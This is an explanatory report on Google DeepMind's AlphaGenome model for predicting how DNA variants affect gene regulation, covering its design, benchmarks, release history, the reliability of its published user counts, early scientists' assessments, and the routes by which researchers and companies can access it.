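# How scientists gained access to AlphaGenome and what they have done with it

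## What AlphaGenome predicts and how it was released

AlphaGenome is an AI model from Google DeepMind that predicts how changes in DNA alter gene regulation. A researcher gives it a stretch of DNA up to one million letters long, and the model predicts what laboratory instruments would measure along that stretch: where cells copy the DNA into RNA, how they cut and join the RNA, which parts of the DNA are open, and which proteins attach to them. If the researcher then changes one letter and runs the model again, the difference between the two predictions estimates the effect of the change. DeepMind opened AlphaGenome to non-commercial researchers in June 2025. In January 2026 it published the model in *Nature* and released the code and the weights (the numbers learned in training), which let others run the model on their own hardware.

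### Why changes outside protein-coding DNA are hard to interpret

The human genome is a sequence of about 3 billion letters (A, C, G and T, for the four chemical bases of DNA). About 2% of it codes for proteins, and scientists understand that part relatively well (Kohli and Avsec, 2026, *AlphaGenome Atlas*). Three letters of coding DNA specify one building block of a protein, so a geneticist who finds a changed letter there can use a table to look up which building block changes. No such table exists for the other 98%, the non-coding DNA. Some of it controls when, where and how strongly genes are active, and much of it can change with no visible effect.

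Everyone's DNA differs in millions of places from the reference genome, the standard sequence geneticists use for comparison, and each difference is called a variant. More than 98% of the variation observed in humans is non-coding, according to *AlphaGenome*, the preprint by Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues in which DeepMind first described the model. A geneticist looking for the cause of a patient's disease can therefore face a very long list of non-coding candidates, nearly all of them harmless. Laboratories cannot test every possible single-letter change, because there are about 9 billion of them, three at each of the genome's 3 billion positions.

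To use a gene, a cell first copies it into RNA, and for most well-known genes it then makes a protein from the RNA. Gene expression is the amount of RNA, or more loosely of protein, that results. A liver cell and a nerve cell carry the same DNA but differ because they express different genes. A variant that halves a gene's expression can cause disease even though the protein itself is normal.

In splicing, the cell cuts out the stretches of the first RNA copy that do not belong in the final message and joins the remaining pieces, called exons. A variant at the edge of an exon can make the cell skip that exon, and a variant elsewhere can create a false edge. Splicing errors can cause spinal muscular atrophy and some forms of cystic fibrosis, according to *AlphaGenome*, the post that launched the model (Avsec and Latysheva, 2025).

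Whether a cell copies a gene at all depends partly on how tightly the DNA is packed. DNA winds around proteins called histones, and together they form chromatin. Biologists call loosely packed chromatin accessible because other proteins can reach its DNA. These proteins include transcription factors, which attach to the DNA and turn genes on or off. Each transcription factor recognises a short pattern of DNA letters called a motif, and changing one letter can destroy a motif or create a new one. Many of these attachment sites are in enhancers, control regions that may lie hundreds of thousands of letters away from the gene they act on. Enhancers can reach such distant genes because the DNA folds back on itself.

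A non-coding variant may act through any of these routes, perhaps in only one tissue, and perhaps on a distant gene. A leukaemia case in the preprint involves several of them. Some patients with T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a blood cancer, carry mutations near the gene TAL1 that do not change the protein it encodes. The mutations create a binding motif for the transcription factor MYB, the surrounding DNA becomes an enhancer, and the cell overproduces TAL1. When Avsec and colleagues gave AlphaGenome one of these mutations, it predicted more of the histone marks that accompany active DNA at the mutated spot, fewer repressive marks near the start of TAL1, and more TAL1 RNA. Experimenters had already worked out this mechanism, so the case tests whether the model can recover a known answer. The training data included no sample of the cell type in which the leukaemia begins, so the team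 used the nearest match, a type of immature blood cell.

### From a million letters to 5,930 tracks

Earlier models that predict laboratory signals from DNA had to trade input length against detail. SpliceAI, a widely used splicing model, and others like it make a prediction for every letter but take in about 10,000 letters or fewer, so they can't account for distant enhancers. Enformer, DeepMind's earlier model, and Borzoi, the strongest general-purpose rival, take in roughly 200,000 and 500,000 letters respectively. However, they average their predictions over blocks of 128 and 32 letters, which blurs fine features such as the edges of exons. Specialised models also tended to beat general ones at their own task. AlphaGenome's designers wanted long input, single-letter output and all the main kinds of measurement in one model.

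The full input is 1,048,576 DNA letters and a marker for human or mouse. Each letter is encoded as four numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. The input is this long so that it can include both an enhancer and the gene it regulates. Of 471 enhancer–gene pairs that experiments had confirmed, 465 fit within a million letters.

The model then processes the sequence in three stages. First, convolutional layers slide small filters along the sequence, each of which responds to a short pattern such as a motif or a splice site. These layers also condense the sequence step by step, until each position in the model's internal representation stands for 128 letters. Transformer layers, which chatbots also use, then pass information between all positions, so that a pattern in an enhancer can affect the prediction at a distant gene. A last set of layers expands the representation back to single letters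 and restores the fine detail from the first stage. Most predictions are then simple weighted sums. Predicting splice junctions, meaning which cut ends join together, requires a separate mechanism that considers pairs of sites. The maps of DNA folding come from a two-dimensional representation of which stretches lie near each other.

Each prediction is a track, which shows one laboratory signal along the DNA in one kind of sample, such as RNA output in the liver. AlphaGenome predicts 5,930 human tracks and 1,128 mouse tracks. Google DeepMind's *Model output metadata* lists the human tracks by type, and the table groups them by the process they measure.

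| What the tracks measure | Laboratory methods | Human tracks | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of RNA along each gene | RNA-seq | 667 | 1 letter |
| Where copying into RNA starts | CAGE, PRO-cap | 558 | 1 letter |
| Splice sites, their use, and the junctions between them | Derived mainly from RNA-seq | 1,472 | 1 letter |
| Chromatin accessibility | DNase-seq, ATAC-seq | 472 | 1 letter |
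| Chemical marks on histones | ChIP-seq | 1,116 | 128 letters |
| Transcription factor binding | ChIP-seq | 1,617 | 128 letters |
| Contacts between distant stretches of DNA | Hi-C, Micro-C | 28 | 2,048 letters |

Coverage is uneven across data types. The RNA-seq tracks come from 285 kinds of tissue or cell, the contact maps from 12, and PRO-cap (a precise way of finding where copying starts) from 6. Researchers studying a cell type that nobody had measured have to use the closest measured one, as the DeepMind team did with TAL1.

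### How DeepMind trained it

The measurements came from four public research consortia: ENCODE, which catalogues the working parts of the genome; GTEx, which measured gene expression in tissues from hundreds of deceased donors; 4D Nucleome, which studies how DNA folds; and FANTOM5, which mapped where genes start. Nearly all of them are bulk measurements of tissue samples or cell lines. A bulk measurement averages over all the cells in the sample, which makes closely related cell types hard to tell apart. In *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, DeepMind researchers Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues describe this as a weakness of the first model.

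The input DNA was much less varied. It consisted of the human and mouse reference genomes, which the DeepMind researcher Kosiorek described as just two examples in a keynote talk, *AlphaGenome*. The model learned which DNA patterns go with which signals from many thousands of genes and control regions at different places in the same genome. It was never trained on differences between people's DNA paired with measurements of their effects, so its predictions about variants are extrapolations from what it learned across the genome.

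Training had two phases. In the first, pre-training, the team drew million-letter stretches from the genomes, shifted them slightly at random, and flipped half of them to the opposite DNA strand. The model predicted the tracks for each stretch, and the training procedure adjusted the model's weights to bring its predictions closer to the measurements. The team trained some models on three quarters of the genome, so that it could test them on the remaining quarter, and others on the whole genome.

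The second phase was distillation, in which one "student" model learns to reproduce the combined output of many "teachers". The teachers were the models that had trained on the whole genome. *Dark DNA Unveiled*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives their number as 64. The team fed the student randomly mutated DNA and trained it to match the teachers' average prediction for each mutated sequence, using no new measurements. Averaging cancels some of the errors that individual models make, and the student keeps most of that benefit but needs only one run. Researchers use the student to assess variants, and it scores a variant in under a second on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip.

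Training AlphaGenome took little computation by the standards of large AI models. According to Avsec and Latysheva, training one model, before distillation, took four hours and half as much computation as training Enformer.

### How it did in DeepMind's tests

DeepMind's team first tested how well AlphaGenome predicted the tracks on parts of the genome that the team had held back from training. AlphaGenome beat the best outside model in 22 of 24 comparisons. The model card on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gives the detailed results. For RNA signal averaged over 32-letter blocks, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement. AlphaGenome predicted differences between cell types less accurately, with a correlation of 0.57 for differences in a gene's expression. For DNA folding, the correlation was 0.79 for the contact maps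 but 0.42 for the differences between cell types.

The 26 variant tests are closer to what most users want. They covered splicing, gene expression, chromatin accessibility, transcription factor binding and the linking of enhancers to genes, and each compared AlphaGenome with the strongest outside model for that task. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (*Nature*, 2026) reports that AlphaGenome matched or beat the outside model in 25 of them.

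The size of the wins varies a good deal. One of the more useful gains concerns eQTLs, variants that are statistically associated with how strongly a gene is expressed. A researcher often wants to know whether such a variant pushes expression up or down. In the preprint, Avsec and colleagues set the bar so that each model would be right about the direction 90% of the time. AlphaGenome could then give an answer for 41% of the eQTLs and Borzoi for 19%. By contrast, one splicing test asked the models to separate disease-causing from harmless variants that lie deep in non-coding parts of genes or leave the protein sequence unchanged. AlphaGenome scored 0.66 there and Pangolin, a specialised splicing model, scored 0.64. (The scale is the area under the precision–recall curve, which reaches 1 when a model ranks every true case above every false one.)

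AlphaGenome's largest relative improvement was in finding the rare variants behind unusual splicing in GTEx donors, where it scored 59% higher than Pangolin. It was the best tool available for the task, but with a score of 0.22 it was still far from reliable. DeepMind also selected and ran these comparisons itself.

The June 2025 preprint gave the variant result as 24 of 26, a figure that still circulates. The extra win since then probably came from a test in which the model had to pick out the eQTL that actually changes a gene's expression from other variants at a similar distance from the gene, with no extra training for the task. AlphaGenome was 1.1% behind Borzoi on this test in the preprint and is 5.4% ahead in the model card. The only other test in which AlphaGenome trailed in the preprint used data from MFASS, a laboratory experiment that measured whether rare variants disrupt splicing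 in short gene fragments. Pangolin won that test by 0.54 to 0.51, and the model card still shows AlphaGenome 5.7% behind.

The model card gives no reason for the change. Several other margins also changed, and some shrank. AlphaGenome's lead over Borzoi in predicting expression differences between cell types, for example, fell from 17.4% to 14.7%. The team had also switched to a different measure of accuracy for one set of accessibility tests. It seems more likely that the team revised the tests generally before publication than that it set out to fix one weak result. The increase from 24 to 25 comes from a test on which the two models had been almost level.

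### The releases in order

DeepMind at first offered AlphaGenome only as a service on its own servers, and later in forms that others could run for themselves.

- **25 June 2025:** DeepMind published the preprint and opened a preview of the API, an online interface through which a researcher's program sends DNA to DeepMind's servers and gets predictions back, for non-commercial research.
- **28 January 2026:** *Nature* published the paper and DeepMind released the code and weights, ending a period in which, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026) noted, the API had been the only way in.
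- **Between 28 January and 8 September 2026:** Google began to offer companies a paid version through Google Cloud, its computing service, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) described as already available on the later date.
- **8 September 2026:** DeepMind launched the AlphaGenome Atlas, a database of precomputed predictions for all of the roughly 9 billion possible single-letter changes.
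- **11 November 2026:** Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaGenome 2*, announced a second model, which makes predictions for individual cell types and which non-commercial researchers can use through the API.
- **17 November 2026:** Google dropped the requirement that Cloud customers apply for approval before using AlphaGenome, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

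Along with the model, DeepMind's January release included the training, validation and test data, except for the GTEx measurements, which it left out for licensing reasons. Outside groups could now retrain the model on their own measurements, which the API had not allowed. Any outside study finished before the release had to rely on DeepMind's servers. Since November 2026, DeepMind's documentation has called the first model AlphaGenome 1, while earlier papers call it AlphaGenome.

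## How many scientists use AlphaGenome

DeepMind says about 9,000 researchers had used AlphaGenome through its API by September 2026, three times as many as in January. The user figures in news reports come from the company, and outsiders cannot see the server records behind them. The figures leave out anyone who runs the model without the API.

### Where the figures come from

The claim that thousands of scientists use AlphaGenome spread on 28 January 2026, when *Nature* published the paper. That day, DeepMind announced that the API was handling more than 1 million calls, or queries, a day from over 3,000 users in 160 countries, according to Blockchain News' *AlphaGenome API by Google DeepMind Achieves 1 Million Daily Calls* (2026).

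News outlets described AlphaGenome's users differently. The Star's *Google unveils AI tool probing mysteries of human genome* (2026) reported that 3,000 scientists had "tested" the model. The BBC's *AI model from Google's DeepMind reads recipe for life in DNA* said they had "used" it, and SiliconANGLE said they had "adopted" the API. These verbs imply different levels of use, but all three reports seem to rest on the same count. Some other articles are reprints, such as the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline's copy of the BBC report, so the amount of coverage doesn't show that the figure was independently confirmed.

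The outlets disagree more seriously about the number of API calls. SiliconANGLE gives about 1 million a day, as DeepMind's announcement did. The Independent's *Google unveils AI that can predict how DNA mutations cause disease* reports that about 3,000 scientists had made 1 million calls since June 2025, citing Pushmeet Kohli, who heads DeepMind's science research. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also mentioned 1 million calls without "a day", according to Blockchain News' *AlphaGenome API Surpasses 1 Million Calls*. The API had been open for 217 days by then, so a total of 1 million would average about 4,600 calls a day.

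The daily figure is more likely to be right. A total of 1 million would be about 330 calls per user over seven months, which is very few for this kind of work. Each letter can change in three ways, so scoring every change in a stretch of just 111 letters, one call at a time, would take about that many calls. It's also easy to drop "a day" when repeating a number.

The later figure, about 9,000 researchers since the model's release, dates from the launch of the Atlas in September 2026. Google DeepMind gave the number to *Nature*'s news team, which covered the launch in *DeepMind's new genome 'atlas' charts effects of all 9 billion human gene mutations* (2026). In its own announcement, the company said only that AlphaGenome had "found widespread use in research".

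If both counts are comparable, the API's growth sped up, from about 3,000 new users in its first 217 days to about 6,000 in the next 223, even though researchers could by then download the weights instead of using the API.

SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome Atlas maps all 9 billion possible human DNA changes* (2026) considered the September number low and attributed this to the need to write code. That is the outlet's own inference, though a plausible one, since DeepMind built the Atlas website partly for researchers who don't program. But the number of scientists who study non-coding variants also limits demand for the API, and nobody has published how many tried to use it and gave up.

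### What the counts measure and miss

Dividing 1 million daily requests by 3,000 users gives about 330 requests per user per day. We can infer almost nothing about a typical user from this average, because programs send the requests and a few programs can send nearly all of them. Avsec and colleagues wrote at the launch that a single call to AlphaGenome could score one variant across all its predicted signals in about a second. A program that sent one request every second would make 86,400 a day, so twelve such programs would account for the entire million.

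The real distribution is surely less extreme, but the number of requests varies greatly with the type of project. A geneticist with one suspicious variant from one patient may need a single request. Another who wants to know which letters matter in a 10,000-letter region has 30,000 possible changes to score. The request count is a fair measure of the load on DeepMind's servers, and it suggests that some people use the model on a large scale. It doesn't measure the number of projects, and it presumably includes repeated runs and tutorial examples.

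DeepMind didn't define "user" when it gave its January user count, so the figure might include everyone who registered or only those who sent at least one request. The September wording, researchers who "had used" the API, suggests the second. Either way, a student who ran one example in July 2025 and never returned counts as much as a laboratory that uses the model every week. Because the count is a running total, it would keep rising even if most people gave up after a month. A count of weekly or monthly active users would be more informative.

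One account can also represent several users. In many laboratories one member does the programming for everyone, so ten biologists may work from predictions that one colleague requested.

AlphaGenome had users in 160 countries. Access was therefore geographically broad, since the United Nations has 193 member states. The count doesn't measure how much AlphaGenome was used in each country, because one user is enough to add a country to the list. The average in January was about 19 users per country, and DeepMind gave no breakdown.

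Several groups fall outside the API figures altogether:

- **People who run the weights themselves.** Hugging Face asks them to log in and accept the terms before downloading, and grants access immediately. After that, their predictions run on their own hardware and add nothing to DeepMind's request count. Researchers planning very large scans have the most reason to do this, so the API figures may miss some of the heaviest users.
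- **Companies.** Businesses use AlphaGenome through Google Cloud, not the API.
- **Visitors to the Atlas website.** Since September 2026 they have been able to look up predictions without sending anything to the model.
- **People who meet the predictions inside other tools.** Ewan Birney, director of the European Bioinformatics Institute, said his organisation was working to add the Atlas's variant scores to Ensembl's Variant Effect Predictor, a widely used program for annotating variants. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions*, reported the plan. If it succeeds, many geneticists could use AlphaGenome's predictions without ever having an account with DeepMind.

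Probably more than 9,000 people have therefore used AlphaGenome's predictions in some form, though far fewer may rely on them regularly. Later API totals will be even harder to interpret because the same API has also offered AlphaGenome 2 since November 2026, so a combined total could rise while use of the first model fell.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can look for public evidence that scientists use AlphaGenome, but none of it is a direct count of users, and each kind can mislead in a different way.

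| Public trace | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of the AlphaGenome papers | Other researchers know of the model and consider it relevant | Reviews and papers on rival models cite it without running it for a biological question |
| Publications that report using it | Someone ran the model for a stated purpose | They appear months or years after the work, and failed attempts often go unpublished |
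| Downloads of the weights | Someone fetched the files | One person or automated system may download them many times, and a download need not lead to a run |
| Code repositories and the user forum | People are installing the software, adapting it or running into problems | Bookmarking a repository takes one click, and experienced users may never post a question |

Publications that report using the model are the best of these for judging scientific use. Their methods sections should state which variants the researchers scored and how they used the predictions, so readers can judge whether the model mattered to the result. A citation count doesn't distinguish between a paper in which the model selected the variant that the team went on to test and one in which it only supplied a supporting panel in a figure after experiments had already established the result.

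Anyone counting citations also has to combine those for the June 2025 preprint and the January 2026 *Nature* paper, without double-counting papers that cite both. The Atlas preprint is a third source of citations. Studies that use the Atlas might cite only that preprint, even though AlphaGenome made all of the Atlas's regulatory predictions.

Because AlphaGenome is so recent, publication delays make it hard to judge from papers how many scientists use it. A team that first tried the API in summer 2025 might need months of laboratory work to check a prediction, then months more for peer review. A small number of finished studies in late 2026 would therefore be equally consistent with thousands of people still using the model and with thousands having tried it but only a few hundred continuing. Only papers from the next year or two can show which is true.

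### How a list of uses became a claim about results

The January coverage often linked the user count to particular diseases. According to The Independent, Kohli said researchers at leading academic institutions, including University College London (UCL), were already using AlphaGenome "to advance research into areas including neurodegenerative diseases, infectious diseases and cancer." The statement doesn't include the number of researchers in any of the three areas or any specific findings.

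Near the top of the same article, The Independent wrote that thousands of researchers had used AlphaGenome to aid studies into those three areas. The sentence combines DeepMind's count of all API users with its separate list of example subjects. A reader would reasonably conclude that thousands of scientists were studying cancer, infections and brain disease with the model. But Kohli's words would also be true if 50 people were doing so and the rest were working on something else or had only tried the software.

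Other reports went further. The first Blockchain News article stated that the API had "already contributed to breakthroughs in personalized medicine and disease modeling", and named no study in support. It also listed pharmaceutical companies among those with access, although the API was open only for non-commercial research. (The article's figures for users and requests are safer to use, because SiliconANGLE's report agrees with them on the number of users and the daily requests.)

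*Nature*'s press release, Nature Asia's *Genomics* (2026), was more careful, saying only that AlphaGenome "could be used" to learn more about genetic diseases, improve genetic testing and inform new treatments. Reports of actual use concerned individual scientists. The New York Times (2026) reported that Marc Mansour, a blood specialist at UCL, was using the model in cancer research, and the BBC described work on obesity and diabetes by Gareth Hawkes of the University of Exeter.

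DeepMind's figures support the claim that thousands of researchers have tried AlphaGenome, and there is good evidence that some of them study cancer. The figures don't show that thousands of researchers have used it to study cancer or brain disorders, let alone discovered anything by doing so.

### What the first users said

Many of the scientists who have publicly described using AlphaGenome have worked with DeepMind. Their accounts are useful because they know the model better than most outsiders, but DeepMind chose whom to work with and which remarks to put in its announcements.

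Large genetic studies had linked many non-coding variants to obesity and diabetes without showing what the variants do. Hawkes told the BBC in January that AlphaGenome's predictions would help determine which biological processes to examine. He valued the model's speed, which lets its predictions guide what researchers test in the laboratory. By September he was collaborating with DeepMind. The University of Exeter's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas, identifying genetic regions that could link to disease* describes the university as among the first in the world to test the Atlas. Hawkes then said that the Atlas helps to "shrink the haystack", in a statement that, as Kahn noted, DeepMind supplied to the press.

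Jonathan Sebat, a psychiatric geneticist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that the Atlas could streamline his laboratory's work because "we literally can just look up everything" instead of computing it. DeepMind's Atlas announcement doesn't list Sebat among its collaborators or the people it thanks. He expected the Atlas to save his group time but had no result to report.

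Julia Zeitlinger of the Stowers Institute for Medical Research, who tested the Atlas before its release, used its maps of DNA motifs to sort transcription factors by what they do in different cell types. She told Fortune that mapping thousands of such sites without the Atlas "would not have been possible", and added that four decades of experiments have validated only a tiny share of the motifs the model predicts. The Atlas is attractive because experiments can't keep up, but for the same reason most of its map has no experimental confirmation yet.

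The most favorable early comments on AlphaGenome's overall usefulness came from two scientists whom DeepMind quoted in its June 2025 launch post. Caleb Lareau of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center called the model a milestone for the field, and Mansour predicted that it would be a powerful tool. Lareau later contributed to the Atlas, and DeepMind thanked Mansour in the Atlas announcement.

Mansour had spent years working out by experiment how the mutations near TAL1 cause leukaemia. He later said that when DeepMind showed him AlphaGenome's predictions for them, he found the match with his results "quite mind-blowing". He also told The New York Times that the model's predictive power fades with distance from a gene. He uses it in his own research but said "we still need to go to the lab" to check its answers.

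Ben Lehner, head of generative and synthetic genomics at the Wellcome Sanger Institute, had no part in the *Nature* study. He said the institute had tested AlphaGenome with 500,000 new experiments and that the model performed "very well". A large outside test is stronger evidence than general praise, but his brief comment doesn't say what the experiments measured or how he defined success. His main reservation was that most existing biological datasets are too small and too poorly standardised for training AI.

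Other experts assessed the paper more than they reported on their own use of the model. Robert Goldstone, head of genomics at the Francis Crick Institute, said the model moves the technology from theoretical interest to "practical utility" but is no magic bullet. Mark Gerstein, a computational biologist at Yale, told The New York Times that he would probably add AlphaGenome to his toolbox, which suggests he wasn't yet using it regularly seven months after the API opened. Katherine Pollard of the Gladstone Institutes called it state of the art. She pointed out that it predicts the effect of one mutation on one standard genome, not the combined effect of all a patient's variants, so doctors are a long way from using it to scan patients' genomes.

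Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, said of such models, "I see no value in them at all right now." His main objection is to the training data. Biologists have spent 25 years trying to list all the splice sites in the human genome and still don't agree on which are real. A model trained on a faulty list may reproduce its errors, and a test based on a similar list would count those errors as correct. This is a serious problem for the splicing predictions, but it doesn't justify dismissing the whole model, because it applies much less to tracks such as chromatin accessibility, which are measured directly, without a list of splice sites.

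## Which route of access suits which analysis

Most academic researchers can get the AlphaGenome predictions they need for free and without special hardware. The API can handle a few thousand variants, and the Atlas already contains predictions for every single-letter change in the human genome. Larger or more unusual jobs require running the model weights on a data-centre chip. Companies must pay for access through Google Cloud.

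| Analysis | Best route |
|---|---|
| Looking up a few single-letter variants without programming | Atlas website |
| Ranking all the single-letter variants in one or more genomes | Atlas download |
| Scoring up to a few thousand variants, including insertions and deletions | API |
| Scoring millions of insertions, deletions or edited sequences | Weights |
| Retraining the model on new measurements | Weights |
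| Comparing a variant's effects in closely related cell types | AlphaGenome 2, through the API |
| Any work by a company | Google Cloud |

### The API

To use the API, a researcher gets a personal key, which identifies them to DeepMind's servers, and installs a free Python software package. An ordinary laptop is enough, and the API is free for non-commercial use.

The API's main limit is volume. Google DeepMind's *Exploring the genome with AlphaGenome* recommends it for analyses that need thousands of predictions, but warns that it is probably unsuitable for more than 1 million. Its speed varies with demand, so researchers can't plan a large job precisely. At about one second per variant, 100,000 variants sent one at a time would take about 28 hours.

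The API is more flexible than a database of stored results because users can submit insertions, deletions, mouse DNA or a sequence they have edited themselves. Someone who suspects that two neighbouring variants act together can put both into the same sequence and compare the prediction with those for each variant alone. The model accepts almost any DNA sequence, but not every prediction is trustworthy. According to its *FAQs*, Google DeepMind has not benchmarked the models on other species, synthetic DNA or large structural variants (rearrangements of long stretches of DNA).

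API users can't retrain the model, and they have to send their sequences to DeepMind's servers. A hospital research group may not have permission to do that with patients' data. Running the weights locally avoids both problems.

### The weights

Non-commercial researchers can download the weights for five models from the model-sharing platforms Hugging Face and Kaggle. One model was trained on the whole genome and is the usual choice for scoring variants. Each of the other four was trained with a different part of the genome left out, so a researcher who wants to test AlphaGenome fairly can pick the one that was not trained on the DNA in question.

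The difficulty is the hardware. According to Hugging Face, DeepMind evaluated all its models on the H100, a data-centre chip. For the version that companies run, Google Cloud requires an H100 or an older A100, with 80 gigabytes of memory. This requirement is also a reasonable guide for academic users, at least for the full million-letter input. Few biology laboratories own such a chip, but many universities have them in shared computing centres.

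The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) at the University of Texas at Austin has installed AlphaGenome on its Vista and Stampede3 supercomputers. The centre provides the software, the reference genome files and a working example. It can't hand out the weights, so each user has to accept the terms and download a personal copy. The user then writes a short Python script and submits it to the queue for a machine with a suitable chip.

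AlphaGenome runs 10 to 100 times slower on an ordinary processor than on a graphics processor (GPU) such as the H100, so TACC's example script stops if it can't find a GPU. A set of 2,000 variants that takes about half an hour on an H100 would take between six hours and more than two days on an ordinary processor. An ordinary processor is therefore usable for a handful of variants, though the API would be quicker.

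A team that has the weights is limited only by computing time. At one variant per second, a single H100 GPU scores a million variants in about 12 days, and eight take a day and a half. A team can also start with the API and switch to a local copy later, because DeepMind's software uses nearly the same commands for both. A script that works on 50 variants through the API needs few changes to run on a million at a computing centre.

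Researchers can also fine-tune the weights by continuing the training on their own measurements. A laboratory that has measured chromatin accessibility in a rare cell type could train the model to predict that signal. DeepMind wrote AlphaGenome in the programming framework JAX, but most academic AI researchers use another framework, PyTorch. Kundaje Lab's *API Reference* (2026) documents the lab's PyTorch version, which includes tools for fine-tuning and for adapters, small sets of extra weights that a user trains while leaving the original model unchanged. Training adapters takes less memory and computation than retraining the whole model. Fine-tuned models remain subject to DeepMind's non-commercial terms.

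### The Atlas

Researchers can now look up the predictions for any of the 9 billion variants in the Atlas. Scoring them all at one second each would take a single H100 about 285 years.

Researchers can query the Atlas through the website without programming, through the API, or through Google Antigravity, a platform for AI agents. The Atlas contains predictions for each variant, the AVI score, which ranks variants by their likely impact, and a breakdown of what produced each score. It also maps where more than 2,500 recurring DNA motifs occur in the genome.

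Google DeepMind says the full dataset takes up 1 petabyte, or a million gigabytes, more than 30 times the size of its database of protein structures. It is so large because each of the 9 billion variants has about 27,000 predictions, one for each combination of experiment and type of score. If each prediction takes four bytes, a common size for a number in such files, the total is just under a petabyte.

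Few people need all of that. Switzerland Omics (2026), a genomics site whose author works on statistical methods for rare variants, describes three much smaller files that researchers can download:

- **AVI scores (88.5 gigabytes):** one score per variant, in raw and ranked form. This is the file for sorting a long list of variants.
- **Splicing scores (20.6 gigabytes):** AlphaGenome's predicted effect of each variant on splicing, for those who want to study that process alone.
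- **AVI contributions (283.9 gigabytes):** how much each type of evidence added to or subtracted from each AVI score.

The three files fit on an external hard drive, and a group can use them to annotate patients' variants on its own computers without sending anything to DeepMind.

The way DeepMind made the Atlas limits its uses. Each prediction is for a single changed letter, so the Atlas can't show what two variants do together. It covers changes to human DNA, not mouse DNA. It stores the predicted effect on each experiment as a single number, so a researcher who wants to see the predicted signal letter by letter, for example to find where a new exon would begin, still has to run the model.

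Žiga Avsec, who leads genomics at DeepMind, told Scientific American that the Atlas is a starting point. The magazine noted that the Atlas is far less accurate than the company's protein database.

### How the AVI score works

A list of 27,000 predictions is too long to compare across thousands of variants. AlphaGenome also doesn't predict whether a protein with a changed building block still works, which is often the most important question about a variant in coding DNA. DeepMind therefore trained a separate, much smaller model to combine AlphaGenome's predictions with other evidence. Switzerland Omics lists its 18 inputs:

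| Evidence | Inputs | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation | 10 | AlphaGenome's predictions, condensed to one number for each type of measurement, such as RNA-seq or splicing |
| Effect on the protein | 4 | The score from AlphaMissense, an earlier DeepMind model that predicts the harm from swapping one protein building block for another, and three markers for variants that disrupt a protein more drastically, for example by cutting it short |
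| Conservation | 2 | How little the position has changed during mammalian evolution |
| Type of variant | 2 | Whether the variant is an insertion or a deletion |

Conservation is useful because evolution tends to remove harmful changes. If a letter is the same in hundreds of mammals, it probably does something important, even if nobody knows what.

DeepMind trained the AVI model to weight its inputs using how common each variant is, rather than whether doctors had classified it as harmful or harmless. People with seriously harmful variants have fewer children on average, so those variants tend to stay rare. The team took variants from gnomAD, a large public database of human genetic variation, and labelled a variant "impactful" if its estimated frequency was below 0.1% even in the ancestry group where it was most common. It labelled the more common variants "neutral".

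But some letter changes are rare simply because that kind of mutation seldom happens. To keep the model from learning this pattern, the team balanced the two groups within each of 96 types of single-letter change, defined by the letters swapped and the letters on either side.

The labels are still crude. Many rare variants are harmless and are rare only because they arose recently. The model can still learn from the labels because harmful variants make up a larger share of the rare group, but no single label is reliable. The 0.1% cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, as Switzerland Omics pointed out, although the site's author approved of avoiding clinical labels. The AVI score could also underrate variants that cause disease only in old age, because they may have little effect on how many children people have.

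To calculate a score, the model multiplies 16 of the inputs (all except the two for insertions and deletions) by weights and adds up the results. It does this twice, with two sets of weights:

*raw score = fixed weights × inputs + variant-specific weights × inputs + constants + adjustment for insertions and deletions*

The fixed weights are the same for every variant. A small neural network generates the variant-specific weights from all the inputs together. It can, for example, give more weight to a splicing prediction when the other evidence suggests that splicing matters at that position. The published raw score is the average from six versions of this model.

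DeepMind then converts the raw score to a rank among all possible single-letter changes:

*AVI = −10 × log₁₀(fraction of changes that score at least as high)*

A variant in the top 10% has an AVI of at least 10, one in the top 1% at least 20, and one in the top 0.1% at least 30. An AVI of 20 means that the variant ranks above 99% of the possible changes, not that it has a 99% chance of causing disease. About 90 million possible changes rank at least that high.

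The breakdown of each score comes from SHAP, a standard method for explaining a model's output. SHAP estimates how much each input moved the score up or down from a baseline, and these contributions add up to the total difference. For example, if a variant's raw score is 3.0 above the baseline, splicing might account for 2.2 of that, conservation for 0.5 and everything else for 0.3. A researcher would then have a good reason to check how cells splice the gene's RNA.

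If most of the 3.0 came from conservation instead, the position probably matters, but AlphaGenome's predictions explain little about what the variant does. In coding DNA, most of a high score may likewise come from AlphaMissense. Anyone who cites a high AVI score as evidence of a regulatory effect should check the breakdown first.

### Google Cloud for companies

A company can't use the free weights even for basic research. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* excludes most organisations outside the non-profit sector "even if conducting non-commercial work", with an exception for journalism. Companies get the model from Model Garden, Google Cloud's catalogue of AI models, and run a private copy on machines they rent from Google.

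Each machine has between one and eight A100 or H100 chips. Before installing the model, the company needs a quota, which is Google's permission to use a certain number of those chips in a region. It can then set the system to add machines automatically as demand rises. The API's limit of about a million predictions doesn't apply, but the bill grows with the number of machines.

Google charges a licence fee on top of the machine rental. It doesn't publish the fee, so a company has to ask Google's sales staff for a quote before it can work out the full cost of a project.

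Google Cloud's documentation also rules out fine-tuning, so a drug company can't adapt AlphaGenome to its own laboratory measurements. A university group with the free weights can adapt the model to its own data. For companies with unusual data, this restriction may be a bigger drawback than the price.

Companies need a licence for the Atlas as well. When DeepMind launched it in September 2026, commercial access through Google Cloud was due "soon".

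### AlphaGenome 2

AlphaGenome 2 is the better choice when the cell type matters. It predicts signals from a DNA sequence for a tissue, cell type or cell state that the user specifies. DeepMind tested it and the first AlphaGenome on eQTLs in immune cells, setting each model's threshold so that 90% of the variants it picked out did affect expression. AlphaGenome 2 found 30% of the causal variants, while the first model found 16% even after DeepMind had fine-tuned it on single-cell data, according to a summary of the announcement on the Korean forum PyTorchKR.

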